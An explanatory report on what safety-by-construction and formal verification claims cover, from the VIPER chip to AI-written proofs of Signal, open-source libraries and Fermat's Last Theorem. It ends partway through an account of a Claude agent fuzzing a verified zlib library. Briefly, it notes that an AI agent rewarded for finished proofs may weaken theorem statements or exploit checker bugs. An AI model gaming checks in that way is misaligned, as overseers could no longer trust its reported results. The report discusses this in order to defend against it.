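# Safety-by-construction claims and the evidence they still need

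## What a claim of safety by construction says

A safety-by-construction claim is a claim that a system is safe because of its design, not because anyone has observed it behaving safely. Programmers support such claims by proving theorems about their code. Cryptographers who work on quantum key distribution, which uses light to share secret keys, appeal to the laws of physics. Nuclear engineers call a reactor inherently safe when its materials and physical laws should keep it under control without a pump starting or an operator acting. Under the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, AI developers would provide something close to a mathematical guarantee about what a system will do.

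Safety by construction is attractive because tests only sample what a system does. A formal proof of a program's correctness can show that the program behaves as expected for all possible inputs, according to *QED at Large*, a survey of verified software by Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020). McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traced the idea to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each showed how to prove a small program correct, Turing in 1948. A developer with such a proof may feel that testing adds little, and that external evaluation (testing or review by people independent of the developer) adds less. How far that is justified depends on what the proof covers.

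### The form of the claim

Most of these claims share one logical shape. If the environment matches the model, and the system is built as described, then the specified property holds. In symbols, with E for the first condition, B for the second and P for the property:

(E and B) → P

P comes from the specification, the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. E is the environment model, a description of the hardware, users, attackers and surroundings that the proof assumes to be true. A proof shows that P follows from E and B, but not that E and B are true of the world or that P amounts to safety. Concluding that a system is safe here and now therefore requires five things: a sound proof, a world that fits E, a system that fits B, a property P that is enough for safety, and some reason to think that none of this has changed since. Each can fail without the others, and each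 failure has its own name in this report.

- *Specification gap*: the proved property leaves out something that safety requires. A landlord orders a burglar-proof front door and forgets that tenants must get out in a fire.
- *Environment gap*: the world differs from the environment model. A garden parasol made for summer breezes meets a winter gale.
- *Boundary gap*: the fault lies in an unproved part, or where proved and unproved parts meet. A steel door hangs in a plasterboard wall.
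- *Checker gap*: the proof is wrong, or the tool that accepted it is. A scale that reads two kilos low passes a suitcase that is one kilo over the limit.
- *Change gap*: the system or its use has changed since the argument was made. A lift rated for eight people gets a marble floor.

The verification boundary separates the parts of a system that a proof covers from the parts it does not. The trusted base is everything unproved that must be correct for the proof to apply to the running system.

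Ordinary code provides examples of all five. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) imagined a program meant to factor a number C, with the specification that it return A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is not the answer anyone wanted. If the programmer then rules out 1, the program may return −1 and −14 (specification). The other four examples come from *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), in Hillel Wayne's newsletter Computer Things. Binary search finds an item only if the list is already sorted (environment). The Rust compiler can prove that the "safe" part of a program has no memory errors, provided that the part marked "unsafe" has none either (boundary). Most proof tools let users assume a statement is true and prove it later, which they can forget to do (checker). An outside service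 can change the format of its replies after the proof is finished (change).

Faults do not always fall clearly into one gap. Programmers once proved binary search correct for unbounded integers, then ran it on machines where a large enough sum overflows. Computer Things acknowledges that this can be called either a wrong property or a false assumption.

Because the claim is conditional, a false premise cancels the guarantee. The system may still work, though, since designers sometimes add assumptions only to make the proof easier. A valid proof can also be useless. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, pointed out that if the specification is logically equivalent to "true", a single step of logic proves that any program meets it. A formal theorem states its assumptions explicitly, as the "if" part of an implication, but Cohn warned in *The Notion of Proof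 in Hardware Verification* that they are easily left out of informal summaries and advertising.

### Three strengths of claim

Designers who argue that a system is safe by construction can make different claims about testing. The most modest claim is that the design makes some tests redundant. In the programming language Haskell, a programmer can declare that a function called *inc* takes a whole number and returns a whole number, and the compiler checks this. Nobody then needs to test whether *inc* returns text. But a version of *inc* that subtracts one instead of adding one passes the same check, so programmers still need to test the arithmetic.

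A bolder claim is that the design replaces a whole class of tests or safeguards. For example, the designers of Euclid, a programming language made for verification, expected programmers to verify every Euclid program. They therefore made no special provision for exception handling, the code that responds when something goes wrong during a run. They wrote that "runtime software errors should not occur in verified programs," in notes quoted by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*.

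The strongest claim is that the design makes external evaluation unnecessary. This claim could be based on an argument by Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, who wrote that deduction from a program's text could, in principle, reveal all the consequences of running it. If that were true in practice, outside testers would have nothing left to find. But Hoare was describing what is possible in principle, which doesn't imply that outside testing is unnecessary.

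Many proponents explicitly claim only the first or second strength. John Kershaw led the project behind VIPER, a microprocessor that its makers advertised as proven. In the foreword to Brock and Hunt's *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991), he wrote that the highest assurance would usually need a combination of methods, because a faulty software tool can label a bad design "correct by construction". In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind with stating the limits and the trusted base of the software proofs they announced. Keles would like people to name the properties they have verified instead of saying "formally verified software".

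The same caution applies outside software. A buyer has to read each designer's own documents to find out which tests the designer proposes to drop, because words such as "provably", "inherently" and "guaranteed" do not specify them.

### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists debated most of this between 1979 and 1989, often heatedly, in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of their main professional society. De Millo and colleagues began by attacking the comparison between program verification and mathematics. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining it to colleagues, rewriting it, generalising it and using it, which exposes errors, rather than by checking a long chain of formal steps. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Program verifications, they argued, don't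 get this scrutiny because they are too long, shallow and dull for anyone to read.

De Millo and colleagues also objected that a person has to turn an informal requirement into a formal program, and no proof covers that step. They argued that a specification and a program should be independent if one is to serve as a check on the other, yet in real projects people adjust each to fit the other. Real specifications are also large and odd, and they change daily. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Even if a machine printed "VERIFIED", the programmer would know that the program was provably correct, but not whether it was safe or what would happen outside the limits within which it worked. De Millo and colleagues also proposed what they called the Titanic effect, that a system fails more severely the more firmly its designer believes it cannot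 fail. They cited the lack of exception handling in the programming language Euclid as an early sign of this, but gave no data.

The paper's prediction that the message would never read "VERIFIED" for any real-life program has held up badly. Ringer and colleagues describe the proof of an operating system kernel that took about 20 person-years at first and had grown to 480,000 lines of specifications and proof scripts by 2014. According to Keles, Anthropic's model Claude has since written a billion lines for the proof assistant Rocq in a single project. A small program checks those lines because nobody could read them all, so readers have to trust the checker and the definitions instead. This makes the argument from readability much weaker but doesn't affect the argument about the informal step.

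Leslie Lamport, an early critic of the paper, took a similar view. Looking back on his *Letter to the Editor*, which the magazine printed later in 1979, Lamport granted that the paper had made excellent observations. But he objected that it offered a false choice between sensible engineering that ignores verification and a wildly unrealistic view of verification held only by its most naive advocates, though he admitted that there had been quite a few of them.

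In a paper for a 1985 symposium on accidental nuclear war, Smith wrote that there was no reason to think a correctness proof would have prevented the false alarm of October 5, 1960. That day, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. People at a hastily convened conference judged an attack unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York.

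The reason is that a designer first forms a model of the world, which has to leave things out, and then writes both the specification and the program in terms of that model. The proof compares the program only with the specification. If the model omits the moon, the specification does too, and the program can still match it perfectly. Smith proposed calling this match "relative consistency" and thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call it correctness. Simulation does not help much with this problem, because a simulation also runs on a model. Smith still found proofs useful, since trying to write one turns up errors, but described them as at best added insurance on top of experience in use.

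The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that an algorithm is a logical structure and we can prove things about it, but a program running on a machine is a causal thing, and deduction cannot settle what it will do. He wrote that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

Ten researchers answered Fetzer in a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They wrote that he had attacked a parody. His article cited nobody who claimed an absolute guarantee about execution on hardware, they said, and many technical papers carefully stated the limits of verification. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, both cited in the article, had held that view. He added that he had never called verification useless, only argued that nobody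 should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

Apart from the insults, the two sides differed less about logic than about who had claimed what. Neither held that a proof covers the physical machine. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later wrote in a column that egdaylight quotes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is nearly Smith's phrase. The ten recommended Avra Cohn's report on the VIPER microprocessor as a current reference for the careful technical work that Fetzer had supposedly ignored.

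### The VIPER affair

VIPER stands for Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a research station of the British Ministry of Defence, designed it in the 1980s for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plant control. A microprocessor cannot be tested exhaustively, so a bug may always remain. MacKenzie explains in *Knowing Machines* that the developers wanted a formal specification and a formal proof of the design to remove that doubt. They kept the chip simple. It has no ordinary interrupts, and it stops when it detects an error.

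An advertisement for seminars in the spring of 1988, quoted by Brock and Hunt, presented VIPER as the first microprocessor on the market with both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". Two of the designers made much the same claim in a technical paper about the gate-level design, the plan of the individual logic circuits. In May 1988, while that advertisement was current, *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (Cohn, 1988) described the proof at the next level up as partially completed.

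NASA commissioned an outside review, for which Brock and Hunt interviewed the designers and Cohn's group at Cambridge and went through the argument one level at a time. The design had four levels of description, from top to bottom: a function giving the effect of each instruction, a "major-state" model of the phases of an instruction, a "block" model of the main units, and the gates. A complete verification had to link each level to the next.

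| Link | What the teams did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major states | A proof by hand, which failed because the major-state description was wrong; then a machine-checked proof by Cohn, with over a million inference steps | Nothing, but no other proof connected with this one |
| Top level to blocks | Cohn worked out the effect of every type of instruction on the block model | The proof that these effects match the top level |
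| Blocks to gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns, chosen to stand in for all possible inputs | Proof that the patterns cover every case; a check of the whole 32-bit arithmetic unit, which the team had examined only in 4-bit slices |

So the one finished machine proof did not extend to the hardware. It also did not verify what the processor computes, as Cohn explained, because both of its levels used the same unexamined expression for the arithmetic unit.

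VIPER's top-level specification also left out resets and memory timeouts, although stopping safely on a timeout was one of the reasons to use the chip for dangerous work. It did not define signed numbers either, so a programmer could not use it to prove that a VIPER program adds two of them correctly. The designers changed languages between the block model and the gates, and no formal theory connected the two. Most of the problems arose at such interfaces, according to a NASA record of the *VIPER project*. Cohn once swapped two line names while turning a diagram into logic, derived plausible results from the faulty version, and found the mistake only by an unsystematic inspection.

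Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified", though its makers had simulated it extensively and checked it informally, which is verification in the ordinary engineering sense. This does not mean that the chip was bad. The errors Cohn found in the specifications did not appear in the manufactured chips, probably because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. But a proof about one document can miss errors in a product built from another, so it is a weak reason to skip testing the product. Cohn, writing as a non-expert in reliability, guessed that the correctness of abstract designs still contributed little to the safety of real systems.

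The designers could fairly answer that they had never hidden the work. They put the design in the public domain, paid for Cohn's proofs and supplied the reviewers with information. In the foreword, Kershaw accepted the gaps in the arithmetic and agreed with Fetzer that nobody can strictly claim a "proof" of a physical device, but he remained confident in the design because of informal argument, simulation and tests of actual chips. Part of the quarrel was over the word "proof". MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw a fundamental disagreement about its meaning, and MacKenzie (1996), in *Proof and the computer*, distinguished the logician's formal derivation from the mathematician's rigorous argument. A buyer of safety equipment could hardly be expected to know which meaning was intended in the brochure.

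Kershaw's team did not rely on either meaning alone. In August 1989 they reran the low-level checks with a new method, which confirmed everything except some comparators that had too many inputs for the tool. They also sponsored a second, independent gate-level design in a different technology to guard against faults in the design software and the manufacturing process, which their verification did not extend down to.

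## Machine-checked proofs and what their theorems cover

VIPER's makers never finished connecting their specification to the gates on the chip. In October and November 2026, two teams used AI to make a similar connection for widely used software. They proved theorems about compiled machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor runs. Both sets of theorems hold only under certain conditions. A very small program can show where such conditions come from.

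### A sorting function, step by step

Suppose a programmer wants to verify a function *f* that sorts a list of whole numbers. The programmer starts by writing a specification. A natural first attempt is that the output must be in order, meaning that for every input list x, no number in f(x) is larger than the one after it.

A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so there is nothing to prove, and a proof checker would rightly accept the theorem. This is a specification gap. The missing condition is that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each as often as before. In symbols, for every list x and every number v:

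count(v, f(x)) = count(v, x)

For the input [3, 1, 3], an empty output now fails, because the input has two 3s and the output has none. A function that drops duplicates and returns [1, 3] also fails, and only [1, 3, 3] passes. Together the two conditions determine the output for every possible list, so any function that meets both sorts correctly.

The proof now takes some work. Insertion sort, for example, puts each number in turn into its place in a list that is already sorted. The programmer proves that one insertion keeps the list sorted and adds exactly one copy of the new number. An empty list is sorted, so by induction the method works for a list of any length.

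Even the better specification doesn't limit time or memory, so a function that takes a year to sort ten numbers would satisfy it. It is also incomplete for a function that sorts customers by age, because it doesn't determine which of two 40-year-olds comes first. Whether that matters depends on the program's purpose, which a proof tool cannot determine.

A proof also needs a model of the machine. Programmers often compare two numbers a and b by checking whether a − b is negative. This check can fail because of the same kind of overflow that broke the proved binary search. On a machine that stores numbers in 32 bits, 2,000,000,000 minus −2,000,000,000 is too large to store and wraps round to −294,967,296, so the program treats 2,000,000,000 as the smaller number. A proof that uses 32-bit arithmetic fails at this step, and the programmer finds the bug.

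The model can describe either a programming language or the processor's own instructions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argued for modeling the instructions because full coverage takes a smaller model and nobody has to trust the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. Leip's team published what it believes is the first machine-checked proof to cover, from start to finish, an ordinary type of Linux program on 64-bit x86 processors, the kind in most PCs.

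A person or an AI then writes the proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, and the assistant's kernel, a small program, checks every step. This checking is why AI has changed the field so quickly. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, pointed out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

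The checker cannot catch mistakes in the trusted base, which for the sorting function consists of the definitions of "in order" and "count", the model of the machine, the kernel, and the computer that runs the kernel. If the programmer typed ≥ for ≤ in the definition of "in order", the theorem would be about sorting in reverse order, and the kernel would still accept a valid proof of it.

### Signal's encryption code

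The messaging apps Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages all use the Signal protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. The proofs apply to its machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture used in most phones. The paper describes them as the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

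The proofs cover the handshake that sets up a conversation, called PQXDH, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys as messages go back and forth. They establish four properties:

- *Handshake secrecy*: an eavesdropper cannot work out the key that two people agree on at the start.
- *Authentication*: each person is talking to the holder of the other's key, and not to an impostor in the middle.
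- *Forward secrecy*: a thief who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.
- *Post-compromise security*: after such a theft, the conversation becomes private again once the two sides have exchanged fresh keys.

*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an announcement saying that the researchers and a mix of AI models first translated these goals into formal specifications, and that human experts reviewed every specification. AI agents then searched for proofs, and Lean's kernel checked each proof against the approved specification, so an agent could not succeed by proving something easier. The project took four weeks.

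The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and definitions of what each AArch64 instruction does. The web summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, gives "over three million lines" of proof instead, but the difference hardly matters because the kernel checks every line either way, and a proof's length is little evidence of security. The 26,000 trusted lines deserve more attention, since an error there could make a theorem hold for the wrong reason. With one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, reviewers have far less to check, but it is still a lot of dense material for people to get right.

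The strength of the theorems also depends on how they model the attacker. A symbolic proof assumes that nobody can decrypt a message without the key, and examines whether an attacker can get a key by intercepting, replaying and recombining messages. In a computational proof, the attacker is any program with a realistic amount of computing time, and the proof limits its chance of success, assuming the underlying cryptographic building blocks are as hard to break as cryptographers believe. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers, while only a symbolic proof covers an attacker who records a handshake now and decrypts it later with a quantum computer. The claim of security against quantum computers therefore rests on the more idealised model of cryptography.

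The verification covers only part of Signal. The team checked a small command-line program linked with libsignal, which sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists the exclusions as group chats, the Android and iOS apps, key generation, and side channels, which are leaks through such things as timing or power use. If a phone's random number generator produced predictable keys, an attacker could guess them and read everything, even though the theorems would still be true. Malicious software on the phone can also read messages on the screen, where they are not encrypted.

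The team found no new flaws in the parts of Signal it examined. The code may already have been good, which is plausible for software that cryptographers have studied for years. The specifications may also have been too weak to catch anything, like the sorting specification that an empty list satisfies. To distinguish these explanations, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into test versions of the program. According to EconoTimes, machine-checked proofs showed that each bug violated one of the symbolic security theorems.

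This is a good test, and anyone who publishes a verified program could copy it. It shows that the specifications rule out at least some mistakes that real programmers made. But two bugs are a small sample, and both were already known, so they are weaker evidence about mistakes that nobody has thought of. The test also covered the symbolic theorems, not the computational ones. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said that the work increased his confidence in the privacy protections of Signal's code, which seems fair.

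### 123 open-source libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, proved a modest property of a large amount of code.

The team started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on enormous numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Each library in OSS-Fuzz comes with small test programs that feed arbitrary data into part of it, and the team automatically converted these into specifications. The corresponding theorem is that the library does not crash on any input under 64 MB, whereas a fuzz test can show only that it did not crash on the inputs tried.

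EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). No amount of fuzzing could have established this, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 inputs under 64 MB.

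*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Tom Smith, 2026) reports that the proof came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, while Keles gives a figure of a billion lines for the same project. As with Signal, a buyer can learn little from the length.

OpenNET's Russian-language *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for the data. Fuzzing is good at finding this sort of error, and OSS-Fuzz had already tested the libraries. Anthropic therefore has a strong case that, for crashes at these entry points, a proof does the job of a fuzz test better.

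The theorems cover much less than the goal Anthropic states when introducing the work, which is that "we need ways to prove that code is free of bugs". An image decoder that returned a black rectangle for every photograph would satisfy the specification because it would never crash. How much the assertions add depends on how many the library's programmers wrote. Each library has only about two test programs as entry points, and the theorems do not cover functions that none of these programs calls.

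OpenNET reports that the team went further in one case and used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a data compression method, conforms to the format's published standard. Code that ran safely but produced the wrong output, such as a black rectangle, would fail a specification of that kind. But most libraries have no such standard, so someone would have to write one before attempting a similar proof.

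The proofs are also restricted to code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design with a simple instruction set, running in a model of Linux. Leip notes that x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V but far more widely used. A compiler turns the same source code into different instructions for each processor, so the theorem is not about the libexpat on someone's laptop and does not easily carry over to it. Fixing a bug in the source code still fixes it on every processor.

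The 64 MB limit is easier to deal with. A developer who wants to rely on the theorem can enforce the limit by making the application refuse larger files, though few assumptions can be enforced so easily.

### Timing and the seL4 kernel

Some assumptions concern the physical machine, as with seL4, an operating system kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). An operating system kernel controls memory and decides what each program may do, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, and its initial proof took about 20 person-years. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec* that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. They add that experts worked on the specification for years before any proof mattered.

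The seL4 project publishes a list of what its proofs assume. The processor has to work as its manual describes, and the computer has to load the kernel properly when it starts. The kernel's short passages of assembly language, including those that manage the processor's caches, have to be correct. Devices such as network cards, which can often write to memory directly, must not overwrite the kernel. The project also proved that seL4, in a suitable configuration, stops programs from reading each other's data, but that theorem doesn't cover information leaked through timing.

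Timing matters because processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small memory that is faster to read than main memory. One program can sometimes work out which memory another program has accessed by measuring how long its own reads take. In January 2018, researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attacks that used such measurements to extract data the processor was supposed to keep private. Many common processors were vulnerable.

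This is an environment gap. The model behind the seL4 proofs does not include how long each instruction takes, so nobody could state in it that timing reveals nothing. The attacks showed that real processors could leak data in a way the model did not contain, but they did not make any theorem about seL4 false. The project had listed timing among its published exclusions, so a careful buyer could have known to ask for measurements on the actual chip. The Signal proofs also leave out side channels, so the same measurements would be worth making there.

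### When AI writes the specification

The Signal team had people review every specification, and Anthropic and Theorem derived theirs from existing tests. Many developers will do neither. They can now easily ask a model to read some code, describe it in Lean, state what it should do, and prove that the code does it.

Formalising a program with an AI model can help find bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had a Claude model examine one of the company's software kits, using a couple of short prompts. It proposed 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which things run. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, accept that the bugs were real. They think the process works because formalising a program forces people and models to spell out their assumptions. But they argue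 that it does not yet show whether the code is correct, because nobody has checked that the model's description matches the code or that the theorem states the property the developers wanted.

SysMoBench tests whether AI can describe real systems in the specification language TLA+. Descriptions by leading models scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the actual code. When researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a widely used database, implements a method called Raft, it returned more or less the version in the appendix of the original Raft paper. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In another case, the description kept old votes that the real program overwrites.

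A formal theorem can misstate the intended claim even when no program is involved. Cornish and colleagues (2026), whose FaithformBench paper Tolmach and Klaus discuss, gave AI systems deliberately false mathematical steps to translate into Lean. One step was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, when the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. One system translated the step but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. Every specially trained translation system in the study silently made changes of this sort, and the systems that were best at translating correct statements made them most often.

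In another study they cite, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Of its translations, 89.5% compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. If every faithful translation also compiled, about a third of those that compiled were unfaithful. A study of Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, found that AI-written specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures, so asking a second model to review the first is only a partial remedy.

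Tolmach and Klaus have a commercial interest in the view that specifications need experts, but the measurements come from other groups. Those studies tested AI output that no person had corrected, so they don't imply that a third of the Signal specifications are wrong. Newer models may also do better than the ones tested. Some concern may remain even then because, as Tolmach and Klaus point out, an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. A developer can remove much of that incentive by finalizing the statement before the agent starts, as the Signal team did.

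Researchers can also check the description of the code. They can replace the AI with a translator that follows fixed rules and prove that translator correct, as researchers did for the C compiler CompCert. It takes less work to run the description and the original program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This doesn't prove that the two are equivalent, but it can catch translation errors quickly.

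### Checking the checker

All of this assumes that the proof checker works. Kleppmann argued that it is "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker because the checker is a small amount of verified code. The best recent example of the precautions is the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote in 2026. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and took 11 days.

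Nobody needs to read those lines, but Anthropic did check the proof in three ways. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so Claude had not added an assumption of its own. A separate program confirmed that the final theorem matches the statement in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics, so Claude had not proved a different theorem that only looks like Fermat's. Anthropic also ran the proof through a second, independently written Lean kernel, so a false proof would get through only if both kernels had bugs that let them accept it.

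These precautions work equally well for software, except for the comparison with a public statement. Mathematicians have agreed for centuries on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line. The trusted specifications and definitions for Signal are 26,000 lines long, and there was no agreed version to compare them with. A developer can therefore follow the same procedure with the same tools and still have a much larger specification gap.

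Proof checkers have bugs, and the developers of Rocq keep a public list of the critical ones found in its releases. Bugs matter even more when a checker protects a running system. Linux lets users load small programs, called BPF programs, into the operating system kernel, which must first make sure they are safe. In one approach, the user supplies a proof of safety with the program, and a checker inside Linux examines it. If that checker accepted a bad proof, it could let a dangerous program into the most privileged part of the computer.

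*Keel* (2026) presents a proof checker that its developers proved sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs. They then fuzzed it alongside the existing checker from a system called BCF, using about 64 million altered proofs, and compared the two checkers' results step by step. When BCF's checker accepted a step that Keel rejected, they examined the step by hand to determine whether BCF's checker had a bug or Keel's specification had left out a valid step. Fuzzing exposed five numbered bugs in BCF's checker, two of which no other method had found. Some inputs also triggered internal warnings that would halt the whole machine under certain settings.

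Keel itself did not crash, hang or leak memory on any of the 64 million inputs. The campaigns were short, about eight hours in total across all parallel processes, so this result alone would not justify much trust. The developers still had a good reason to run them despite the proof. They write that fuzzing cannot add to a proof, "but it tests what the proof trusts". The proof covers C code under a mathematical description of how C behaves, while the fuzzed program had gone through a real compiler and used real memory.

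## Searches for faults in verified software

Keel's developers fuzzed their own checker. Outsiders have also searched for faults in other people's verified software, in one case for more than eight months. Where they found faults matters more than how many they found, because a fault inside the verification boundary is evidence against the proof, while one outside it is evidence that the proof did not cover the whole system.

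### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent even when one crashes or the network loses a message. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched for faults in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi run copies of a service on several servers, which appear to clients as a single reliable server. Chapar stores data and is designed so that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. For example, anyone who can see a reply can also see the message it answers.

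The team read the code and the specifications, wrote tests, and built a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs in all.

| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code between the proved part and the outside world | 11 | Servers crashed, hung, lost data or gave wrong answers |
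| Specifications, including a faulty check in a sample program | 2 | A wrong program could pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | The prover failed to start, or the tools reported success after it had stopped |

None of the bugs was in the protocols, the rules that keep the servers consistent, although the team specifically looked there. IronFleet had the fewest unproved components, and the team found no bugs in its interface code.

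The specification bug in IronFleet concerns repeated requests. Suppose a client sends a server a request to add one to a counter and gets no reply. The network may have lost either the request or the reply, so the client sends the request again. If the server carries out both copies, the counter goes up by two. IronFleet's code ignores the second copy, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to disable the protection, and the altered program still passed verification.

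IronFleet's developers confirmed the omission but did not consider it a bug. They already knew about it, read the formal property as not covering repeated requests, and thought the application could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code saying so. No user of the original program would have seen a wrong answer. The risk is that someone later rewrites that part of the code, accidentally breaks the protection, and takes the successful proof as a sign that the code still works.

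The worst interface bug in Verdi was in how it saved snapshots to disk. Verdi keeps a log of events, and after every 1,000 it saves a snapshot of its whole state and clears the log. The interface code deleted the old snapshot before writing the new one, instead of after, so a server that crashed between the two steps lost its data. This was a boundary gap, because the proof covered the protocol and assumed that the disk code worked.

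Another of the 11 bugs is harder to classify. When a server had been offline and was more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server crashed while listing the missing entries. The function responsible, which Verdi's tools had generated from proved code, called itself once per entry until it ran out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished calls. The theorem was still true because the proof did not model memory limits, but the recovering server could have crashed the others one after another. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the bug to the runtime. The claim that the proved code had no bugs therefore means only that the code never violated a proved property.

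The tool bugs had little to do with logic. IronFleet came with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on starting. The build tool read only the first line of the results, missed the crash message, and reported that the program had passed. It would have passed any program, even one that asserted something false. This is a checker gap, even though the checker's reasoning component was fine.

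To find out whether the proofs had helped, the team also went through a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 (2%) were in protocols, and each system had at least one. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, protocol bugs are common in mature software, and a long search found none in the three verified prototypes, which is good evidence that the proofs worked. But a protocol proof leaves much to other methods, because about 70% of the 555 bugs were in single-machine storage or management tools.

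### Compilers and runtimes

Even a fully proved program relies on other software to run. CompCert, the proved C compiler, removes some of that dependence. Its theorem guarantees that the machine code behaves as the source code specifies, provided that the compiler finishes and the source program avoids undefined behaviour, which means operations whose effect the C language does not define.

In 2011 a team tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Fonseca and colleagues report that the team found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. Those 11 were in CompCert's unproved front end, which reads the source code, not in the proved stages that optimise it.

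*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what CompCert's correctness theorem depends on. CompCert's developers wrote most of the compiler in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. A program called an extractor translates that code into the language OCaml so that it can run. CompCert may be the only major program that relies on the extractor, so the extractor has had little testing, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extractor bug that makes CompCert produce wrong code.

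Coq has had about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that any of these has damaged CompCert, because CompCert's developers would have had to trigger the bug by mistake, in a way that looked innocent to readers and affected compiled programs too rarely for testing to reveal. This argument is convincing for honest human programmers, but less so for an AI agent that tries enormous numbers of proof steps and gets a reward for each one the checker accepts.

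Faults can also enter through axioms, which are statements that Coq accepts without proof. CompCert uses axioms to call outside code. A programmer who wants to say that an outside constant is a natural number below 10 might type "below 0" by mistake. No natural number is below 0, so this axiom would make every statement provable. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend guarding against such mistakes by proving that at least one value fits the description, such as 0 for "below 10".

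A search in April 2026 reached the software beneath Lean. Ten AI agents had written and verified lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked it. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modeled on past attacks on zlib.

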